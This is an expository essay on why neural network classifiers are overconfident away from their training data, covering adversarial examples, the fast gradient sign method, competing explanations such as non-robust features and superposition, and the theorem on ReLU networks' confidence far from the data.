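# Overconfidence of neural networks away from the training data, and the trade-off between ease of optimisation and local stability

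## What a classifier's confidence is, and the claim made in 2014

A neural network that sorts images, sounds or texts into classes returns a probability for each class. When an input resembles the data the network learned from, the highest of these probabilities is a rough guide to how often the network's answer is right. On inputs unlike that data, networks often give probabilities close to 1 to wrong answers, or to answers about inputs that belong to no class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that both errors occur because the networks in common use respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, and that engineers built them like that because nearly linear networks are easy to train. They ended by calling for training procedures that produce more stable models.

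### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a label. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels. With three numbers per pixel (red, green, blue), the photograph is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the task is to find a good function from that list to "cat" or "dog". The function has a fixed form with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers use one part of their labelled examples, the training data, to set the weights. They hold back another part, the test data, to measure how well the classifier does on examples that did not influence the weights. The test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a high test score is weak evidence that the classifier will do well on other kinds of input.

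The network does not produce a label directly. It computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits for an image are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

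Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 doubles those differences, which keeps the ranking the same but raises the probability of "cat" from 0.844 to 0.980. The probabilities sum to 1 for any input, so even for a photograph of a teapot, the classifier divides all the probability among cat, dog and horse. The closest the output can come to "none of these" is one third for each class. That requires three equal logits, and nothing in the formula makes the logits equal for teapots.

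### What training changes

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true class. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the image really shows a cat, 2.17 if it shows a dog and 3.17 if it shows a horse. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) derives this loss from the principle of maximum likelihood, under which the best weights are those that make the observed training labels most probable.

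Gradient descent then adjusts the weights by repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and taking a small step in the opposite direction. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how fast it rises. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so it is usually called stochastic gradient descent.

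The slope of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others; *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a short derivation. For the cat image the three slopes are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042, so gradient descent raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The slopes shrink towards zero as $p$ approaches 1 but never reach it while the logits are finite, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits on examples that the network already classifies correctly.

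A neural network computes its logits in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result, $a$. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer (*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, 2025). A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, a)$. A ReLU is on when $a$ is positive and off otherwise. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every logit is exactly a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. A set of inputs over which this holds is called a linear region, and these regions together cover all possible inputs. The network is "nearly linear" to the extent that the slopes change little from one region to the next.

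The calculus that gives the gradient for the weights also gives one for the input. The simplest case is a two-class model with a single logit $z = w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the weights, and with $p$ the probability of the class labelled 1. For an example with label $y$ (0 or 1), the two gradients of the loss are

$$\nabla_w = (p - y)\,x, \qquad \nabla_x = (p - y)\,w.$$

Ordinary training uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, moving the weights against it to improve the model on a fixed example. Moving the input along the input gradient makes a fixed model do worse. The fast gradient sign method, the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of the input gradient's components.

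### Two ways for confidence to go wrong

From here on, confidence means the largest probability a model assigns to any class for a given input, which is 0.844 in the example. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a model calibrated if, at every level of confidence, that number matches the fraction of its predictions that are right. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. A model that is right less often than its confidence implies is overconfident.

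To measure the gap, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this calibration error was 16.53% for a 110-layer network and 4.85% for a five-layer network of a 1998 design. They explained the error partly by the slope described above. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. It reduced the 110-layer network's error to 1.26% without changing any predicted class.

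The 2017 finding of overconfidence on ordinary test data does not hold for every later network. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer ones were *under*confident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 9.4%, most of it from underconfidence.

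When the images were blurred, noisy or unusually hard, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both old and new models. The older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones had been underconfident, so the same shift mostly brought them closer to calibration. Temperature scaling did not carry over to these images. On the most heavily corrupted ones, it left EVA's calibration error 3.4 percentage points higher than with no correction. A model's calibration on test data, good or bad, reveals little about how it behaves on other data.

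"Elsewhere" means off-distribution inputs, which the process behind the training data would almost never produce. Many of them have no correct class, and for those any high confidence is overconfidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then gave it pictures of clothes. The network's uncertainty was a good detector on the whole, since it was higher for a randomly chosen garment than for a randomly chosen digit about 97% of the time. But some garments still got very low uncertainty, even though this is about the easiest version of the problem that researchers use.

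### Near the data and far from it

The 2014 argument covers two sorts of off-distribution input that have little in common on the surface.

One sort of off-distribution input lies very close to a real example. If someone slightly changes every pixel of a test image that the network classifies correctly, choosing the changes to make the network err, the changes are called an adversarial perturbation and the altered image is called an adversarial example. The altered image still has a correct label, which a person would usually give without hesitation. It is off-distribution because a camera or pen would produce that exact pattern of changes only by an extraordinary coincidence.

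The other kind of input lies far from all the data. Random static, the simplest example, has no correct label, and nobody needs to choose it carefully. Goodfellow and colleagues called such inputs "rubbish class examples".

They tested both on MNIST with a maxout network, a relative of the ReLU network whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also fed it 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. For 98.35% of these, it gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%.

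Whether two inputs are near each other depends on how one measures the size of the change between them. The Euclidean norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank changes differently. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.25 has a maximum norm of 0.25, but a Euclidean norm of $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$. Turning one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1 on both measures, so it is the larger change in the maximum norm but the smaller in the Euclidean norm.

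Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm because sensors have limited precision. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that is smaller than this at every pixel. On MNIST, however, they used a limit of 0.25, far above 1/255. They justified this on the grounds that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people still read the altered digits easily. This argument is reasonable for digits, but it is different from the one about sensors and does not transfer to photographs.

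### The discovery, and who was to blame

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered and named adversarial examples in image classifiers. They searched for a change of small Euclidean norm that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. They found such changes reliably, and on ImageNet the changes were too small for a person to notice. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including ones with a different architecture and ones trained on different examples.

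At the time, nonlinearity seemed the likely cause of adversarial examples. A deep network is a very flexible function, so its output might vary erratically between the training points. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a random test image is almost never one, but so densely spread that one lies close to every image.

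Two of their own findings are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Separately trained networks went wrong on the same image, which there would be no reason to expect if the errors came from erratic behaviour peculiar to each network. The attack also worked on a shallow softmax classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels and so involve no nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues used these two findings to argue the opposite, that networks were vulnerable because they were too linear.

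### Three claims

Their argument runs through the introduction and the closing paragraphs of the paper, and it contains three separate claims:

1. Linear responses are overconfident at points off the data distribution.
2. Designers chose this linearity because it makes networks easier to optimise.
3. Better optimisation methods could train models that are more nonlinear and more locally stable, meaning that their output changes little when the input changes a little.

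They connect the first two claims in one sentence: "Ease of optimization has come at the cost of models that are easily misled." But the claims need different kinds of evidence, and any one could be false even if the others are true.

The overconfidence claim concerns how trained networks behave, and it is the best supported of the three in the paper itself, with experiments both near the data and far from it. It combines two mechanisms. Many tiny input changes have to add up to a large change in a logit near the data, and the logits have to grow with distance far from it. Linearity would produce both, but removing one from a network could leave the other in place.

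Goodfellow and colleagues supported the claim about design mostly by citing what engineers had intended. They noted that ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear by design, and that engineers tuned the older sigmoid networks, whose units flatten out at both ends, to stay mostly in their nearly straight middle section. They also tried to train various models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, whose units respond only near a stored point. Every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack ended with a high error on its training data. This is evidence of a trade-off, but they trained these models with stochastic gradient descent, and a different algorithm might have succeeded.

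The 2014 paper suggested that better optimisation methods might, in the long run, overcome the trade-off between ease of optimisation and local stability. A theorem supports this possibility. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, including a function that is flat around every training point and still gives different points different labels. A purely linear model cannot do this. A network can therefore represent a stable classifier, and the difficulty is getting training to find one.

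However, "better optimisation" can mean either an algorithm that is better at minimising the usual loss or a new objective that explicitly rewards stability. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that ordinary supervised training does not require resistance to adversarial examples. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training points, so a function that is flat around those points can have exactly the same loss as one that is steep there. Even a perfect minimiser of that loss would need something else to make it favour the flat function. More nonlinearity would not be enough by itself, since a function with many pockets of error, like the one Szegedy and colleagues imagined, is highly nonlinear but unstable.

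## How many small input changes add up in a linear model

Take the two-class model with a single logit $z = w^\top x + b$, and change its input from $x$ to $x + \eta$. The logit changes by

$$w^\top \eta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\eta_i .$$

Suppose an attacker may set each $\eta_i$ anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The terms of the sum do not depend on one another, so the attacker can maximise each one separately, choosing $\eta_i = \epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $\eta_i = -\epsilon$ where it is negative. Each term then equals $\epsilon |w_i|$. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the total shift is

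$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each input separately, so it does not depend on the number of inputs $n$, while the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has $n = 150{,}528$ inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$. Goodfellow and colleagues used this $\epsilon$ to attack GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, because it matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale. Changing a single input can move the logit by at most 0.00007, but changing all of them together can raise it by about 10.5. That would raise the probability of a wrong class from 0.01 (a logit of −4.6) to 0.997.

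If each $\eta_i$ has the same size as before but a random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03. The attacker's choice of signs makes the shift larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, here 388. So a classifier can barely respond to random noise and still fail under a chosen change that is no larger at any pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture, because a faint pattern that lines up with the weights can affect the output more than much stronger patterns that do not.

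### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector to line up with. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss $J$ near the input by its tangent:

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(x).$$

The last term is the same kind of sum as before, with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the same choice maximises it:

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big).$$

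On the two-class linear model, the fast gradient sign method subtracts $\epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$ from the input when the true label is 1 and adds it when the label is 0. No other change of at most $\epsilon$ to each input value raises that model's loss more. For a deep network, the attack's effectiveness depends on how well a linear approximation matches the loss near the input. The method needs one gradient computation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a numerical search for each image.

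The method doubles as a test of the linear explanation. If a network's response curved sharply within a distance of $\epsilon$, the tangent would often point the wrong way and the attack would often fail. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it seldom did:

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
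| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The preprocessed CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ is about a fifth of a pixel's normal variation. A logistic regression that separated threes from sevens with 1.6% error had 99% error at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

Goodfellow and colleagues also took one image of a 4 and plotted the network's ten logits while varying $\epsilon$ from negative to positive. The curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the network's answers stayed wrong over wide ranges of $\epsilon$. This is evidence against the idea that errors occur in tiny scattered pockets, at least for that image and network. The error rates are weaker evidence for linearity than they look, because the attack only has to raise the loss enough to succeed, and it will do that even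 on a moderately curved function if the gradient's signs are roughly right.

### Why one attack fools several models

The linear view also gives a reason why a perturbation computed for one network often works on another. The effect depends on the direction of the change, and many directions are good enough. In the example with 150,528 inputs, suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's at only 60% of the inputs. The perturbation built for the first model pushes the second model's logit in the intended direction at 60% of the inputs and in the opposite direction at 40%, so the net shift is a fifth of 10.5, or 2.1. That is still nearly eighty times the typical shift from a perturbation with random signs.

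Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that independently trained networks have similar weights because they all resemble the linear classifier that one would get from the same data. To test this, they built adversarial examples against a maxout network and ran two shallow models on them, a softmax regression and an RBF network. When the softmax regression and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

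The gap of 30 points fits the proposal. But 54.3% is still well above the 11% or so expected if two models chose at random among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took the RBF network's agreement as a sign that it, too, behaves partly like a linear model. The agreement could equally come from the digits themselves. If some fours are easily turned into nines, any reasonable classifier, linear or not, will tend to make that mistake.

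Two controls tested other explanations for the errors. The first tested whether they come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging several networks should remove. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, still misclassified 91.1% of the examples built against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those built against a single member. The second tested whether classifiers fail because they learn only to tell classes apart and never what a digit looks like. In that case a generative model, which also learns the distribution of the images, should do better, but the one tested had an error rate of 0.88% on clean digits and 97.5% under attack. The ensemble result is convincing, but the second control covers only one generative model, of a type that few people use now.

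### The score grows as well

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the central step of the argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The shift $\epsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs, but the original score $w^\top x$ can grow with it too. What counts is their ratio. Ignoring the constant $b$, the smallest $\epsilon$ that flips the decision is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{|w^\top x|}{m\,n},$$

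and if the numerator grows in proportion to $n$, adding inputs makes no difference.

They checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size to separate threes from sevens. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. To make either one misclassify 99% of the test digits, they had to change the pixels by a root mean square of about 0.16, even though the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

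They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images gives almost no weight to the left half and equal weights across the right half. To move an image to the classifier's boundary, one must turn the right half grey, and a person couldn't tell which class that image belongs to. The images have 10,000 pixels and the model is exactly linear, so neither high dimension nor linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples.

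Both sides are right under different assumptions about how images line up with the weights. In the example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, suppose the pixel values vary around zero with a typical size of 0.5. If every pixel value has the same sign as its weight, the score is about 753, and an attacker needs $\epsilon = 0.5$ to flip its sign. If the image is unrelated to the weights overall, the contributions mostly cancel, so the score has a typical size of about 1.9 and $\epsilon = 0.0013$ is enough. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that nearly copy their neighbours, so the image stays as well aligned with the weights as before. The enlargement test therefore doesn't test what happens when extra inputs add new, nearly independent variation.

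Tanay and Griffin offer their own explanation of how a classifier becomes poorly aligned with its data. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Adding a large weight in a direction of little variation barely changes the scores of real images, but it tilts the boundary until it passes very close to them. In one calculation with normally distributed data, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the examples.

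Tanay and Griffin produced such a tilt by replacing 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the classifier's weight vector deviated by about 3% of a right angle from the line joining the two class averages. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted the noise images too, and the deviation rose to 97% of a right angle. Barely visible, noise-like changes then fooled it, much like those that fool deep networks on ImageNet. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues on one point, since it shows that a purely linear model can have adversarial examples with barely visible changes. But the classifier had them only after overfitting, and Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting caused them in deep networks as well.

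### Is the network straight along the attack?

The linear explanation also works only if deep networks are nearly linear over the distance the attack covers. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, using an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two inputs crosses into a new linear region. If an image and its attacked version lay in the same region, the network would be exactly linear between them.

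Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its attacked version crossed many regions, and usually more per unit of distance than a line in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of their two image sets, the median ratio between the two rates was 1.36, and the middle half of the cases ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The lines crossed fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

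A network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions, because most of its thousands of units may hardly change the slope when they switch on or off. A curve made of a thousand short segments, for example, can be nearly straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ran a second test, comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the way. On average the gradients differed by more than 250%, so the slopes were not similar.

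This is the best direct evidence against near-linearity, but it may overstate the case. Let $f$ be the gap between two logits. Its change along the attack is

$$f(x+\eta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \eta^\top \nabla f(x + t\eta)\, dt ,$$

which depends only on the part of the gradient that points along $\eta$. Suppose the gradient changes by a vector 2.5 times its own length, at right angles to $\eta$. The gradient as a whole is now off by 250%, yet the tangent still predicts the effect of the attack exactly. With thousands of input dimensions, there is a great deal of room for changes at right angles. If the 250% describes the whole gradient, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's account of the test suggests, it rules out using one tangent plane for the whole neighbourhood. It leaves open whether the network is roughly straight along the one line that the attack follows.

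Repeated attacks give clearer evidence of curvature. In projected gradient descent, the attacker repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step that increases the loss, moving the result back within the allowed limit if it goes outside. On a linear two-class model, every step has the same signs, so the attack ends at the same point that the fast gradient sign method reaches in one step. On real networks, the repeated attack succeeds more often than the single-step one, and this advantage must come from nonlinearity. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, counted this advantage as the main weakness of the linear hypothesis.

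The linear explanation explains well why an attack can work in one step with little computation, but it explains the full extent of the vulnerability less well. Making a network less linear does not reliably help either. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers had not turned out to be more robust.

### Features that predict well and break easily

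Salvatore and colleagues found no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, and proposed an explanation based on the dimension of the set of inputs that a network classifies confidently. Other alternatives to the linear explanation include one based on the data and another based on how networks store what they learn.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that really do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They defined a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

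$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful feature that fails this condition is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

Their main experiment started with a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. For each training image, they picked a class at random, changed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and gave it that class as its new label. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

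Some visible information might have leaked into this data set, since a perturbation towards "cat" could make an image very slightly more cat-like to a person. To guard against that, Ilyas and colleagues made a second version in which they moved every image to the next class in the list instead of a random one. Visible dog features, for instance, then always came with the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would do worse than chance on the real test set. The network trained on this version got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with shifted ones.

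These results are hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's suspicion of overfitting. If the perturbations worked only because of chance patterns in the training sample, a network trained on them should have learned nothing useful for new images.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, which they had trained on perturbed images. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on clean test images and 48.2% under attacks with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave only 4.5% under the same attacks. The type of network and the training algorithm were the same in both cases, so the network's near-linear design cannot be the whole cause of its vulnerability. The robust network itself reached 82.5% under these attacks, so the new training set reproduced only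 part of its robustness.

If their account is right, an attack should also transfer to another network to the extent that the other network uses the same non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and the architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled most often. They acknowledged exceptions, since some adversarial examples are just errors. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial perturbations that did not transfer between models, and a network trained on those learned nothing useful.

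This account has more in common with the linear explanation than the debate suggests. Suppose two features are normally distributed, with means of opposite sign for the two classes. Feature A has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. Feature B has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A alone predicts the right class 84% of the time, and B alone 98%. The best classifier is linear, with weights equal to the mean divided by the variance, which is 1 for A and 40 for B. A typical example of the positive class scores $1 \times 1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$. Lowering B by 0.2 reduces this score by 8, to −3, which changes the predicted class, while lowering A by 0.2 reduces it by only 0.2.

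Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for two normally distributed classes. In their model, the classifier is vulnerable because the distances that matter in the data differ from the distance that limits the attacker. It puts a large weight on a direction in which the data vary little, as Tanay and Griffin described, but here that weight improves accuracy on new examples. The dot-product argument explains how the effects of many such directions add up.

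### More features than dimensions

The other rival account concerns how a network represents features, which the existence of non-robust features in the data does not determine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. Suppose a layer stores each feature as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

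Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit interference between overlapping features. Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and a threshold removes any reading below 0.2. A normal image that fully activates one of the 50 adds 0.1 to the reading, which the threshold removes. An attack that activates all 50 at a strength of 0.1 adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which passes the threshold. This is the dot-product argument applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. However, the threshold makes the response nonlinear, and the same accumulation can happen again at each later layer.

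They tested the idea in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. The model stores more features when they are sparser, meaning that each is zero more often. They trained 30 such models at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with a perturbation whose Euclidean norm was 10% of the average input's. The more features a model stored per dimension, the more its reconstruction error increased under attack. This increase dipped clearly at one point, where the models arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. They also tested the reverse direction and found that training the toy models on perturbed inputs reduced the number of features per dimension.

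Gorton and Lewis could run only the second kind of intervention on a real network, the ImageNet classifier ResNet18, because nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in such a network. They could not measure it directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. At a fixed number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of more robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may simply produce less varied outputs, which would be easier to rebuild however much the features overlapped.

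In the last stage of ResNet18, an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features were active for clean images, 128 after the single-step fast gradient sign method, and 351 after projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps. This difference between the two attacks fits the idea that interference builds up from layer to layer, and the dot-product argument at the input does not predict it.

Superposition may also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its overlapping features, and this arrangement determines which perturbations work. Networks trained on similar data would then share weaknesses. The paper describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, a more modest claim than Gorton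 and Lewis's suggestion that it might be the primary cause.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two rival accounts, proposing that training on perturbed inputs makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model but set in advance which features were robust by multiplying 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. After training on perturbed inputs, the model dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested. The normally trained model dropped none at the two highest levels.

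The match is exact, but the set-up nearly guarantees it. At the highest sparsity tested, about three of the strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so a typical input has a norm of almost 10. The attacker can change the input by a tenth of that norm, which is roughly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. No training method could protect the weak features from a change that large, and the model loses almost nothing by dropping them. Elimadi also ran the comparison without planted features, and training on perturbed inputs again led the model to drop more features. But Elimadi had chosen the four sparsity levels from the range where that difference appears consistently.

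## Why confidence grows far from the training data

An attacker who starts from a real image has to align thousands of small changes with the weights, but far from the data a confident answer requires no such alignment. In the two-class linear model, multiplying an input by 10 also multiplies $w^\top x$ by 10, so almost any input gets a confident answer once it is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why linear models give confident answers to meaningless inputs. A deep ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so its slopes could change as the input moves outward in a way that keeps the logits close together. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in almost every direction the slopes stop changing beyond some distance, and that confidence then climbs towards 1.

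### A ray ends in one linear region

For any input $x$, the points $\beta x$ trace a ray as $\beta$ grows from zero. This is a straight line that starts at the origin (where every input number is zero), passes through $x$ and goes on forever. The ray crosses from one linear region into another, and the proof begins by showing that it eventually stays in one.

The number of regions is finite, because $N$ units have at most $2^N$ on/off patterns. Each region is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each unit, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back, because the stretch outside would lie between two points of the region. Since it enters each region at most once, it stays in one region for good after finitely many crossings.

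In that last region, every logit has the form $f_k(\beta x) = \beta\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the slopes for class $k$ and $a_k$ is a constant. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$. Its lead over another class $j$ is

$$f_k(\beta x) - f_j(\beta x) = \beta\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + (a_k - a_j).$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\beta$ and the second stays fixed, so the lead grows without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k}$ gives

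$$p_k(\beta x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(f_k(\beta x) - f_j(\beta x))}} .$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so $p_k$ tends to 1.

For example, suppose there are two classes and no constants, and the gap between the logits at $x$ is 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62%. The gap grows to 5 at $10x$ and 10 at $20x$, so the confidence rises to 99.3% and then 99.995%. Constants only delay this increase. If they subtract 3 from the gap, it is −2.5 at $x$, 2 at $10x$ and 7 at $20x$, so the classifier is 92% confident in the second class at $x$ but 99.9% confident in the first at $20x$.

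The proof makes no assumptions about the training data, the labels or the loss, so it also applies to a network with random weights. Training affects how far out the confidence becomes extreme, because steeper slopes make this happen at a shorter distance.

### What the theorem needs

The argument requires one class to have a strictly larger slope along the ray than all the others. Hein and colleagues therefore assumed that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which limits ties to a vanishingly small set of directions. They found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption, but strictly speaking, many do. If a fully connected network has fewer first-layer units than inputs, there are usually directions in which every first-layer unit eventually switches off, after which all the logits are constant. But if the units' signs are independent and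 equally likely to be positive or negative, a first layer of 100 units switches off completely in only about one direction in $2^{100}$, so the exception hardly matters in practice.

The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, max and average pooling, and the "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the analysis to inputs in which only one number grows, such as a patient record with a single wildly wrong value. They also looked at other measures of uncertainty and at averages over several networks, which may not become confident. If three out of five networks become certain of one class and the other two of another, the average probability of the first class settles at 60%. Moving the input further away then doesn't change the average, so the uncertainty no longer depends on distance.

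Temperature scaling cannot help, because dividing all the logits by a constant $T$ only divides the lead by $T$, and the lead still grows without limit. In the example without constants, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence at $20x$ to 99.3%, but at $40x$ it is back at 99.995%. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help either, since these inputs pass any threshold.

Avoiding the theorem requires changing what the network computes, which a common component called layer norm already does. It subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs from each output, then divides by their standard deviation. Doubling a very large input roughly doubles both the outputs and their standard deviation, so the growth cancels. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. They proved that with at least one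 layer norm, the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a fixed bound for every input. Without one, there is always some training set for which this average grows without limit. When they fitted small ReLU networks to simple curves, the predictions of ordinary networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those of networks with a layer norm levelled off.

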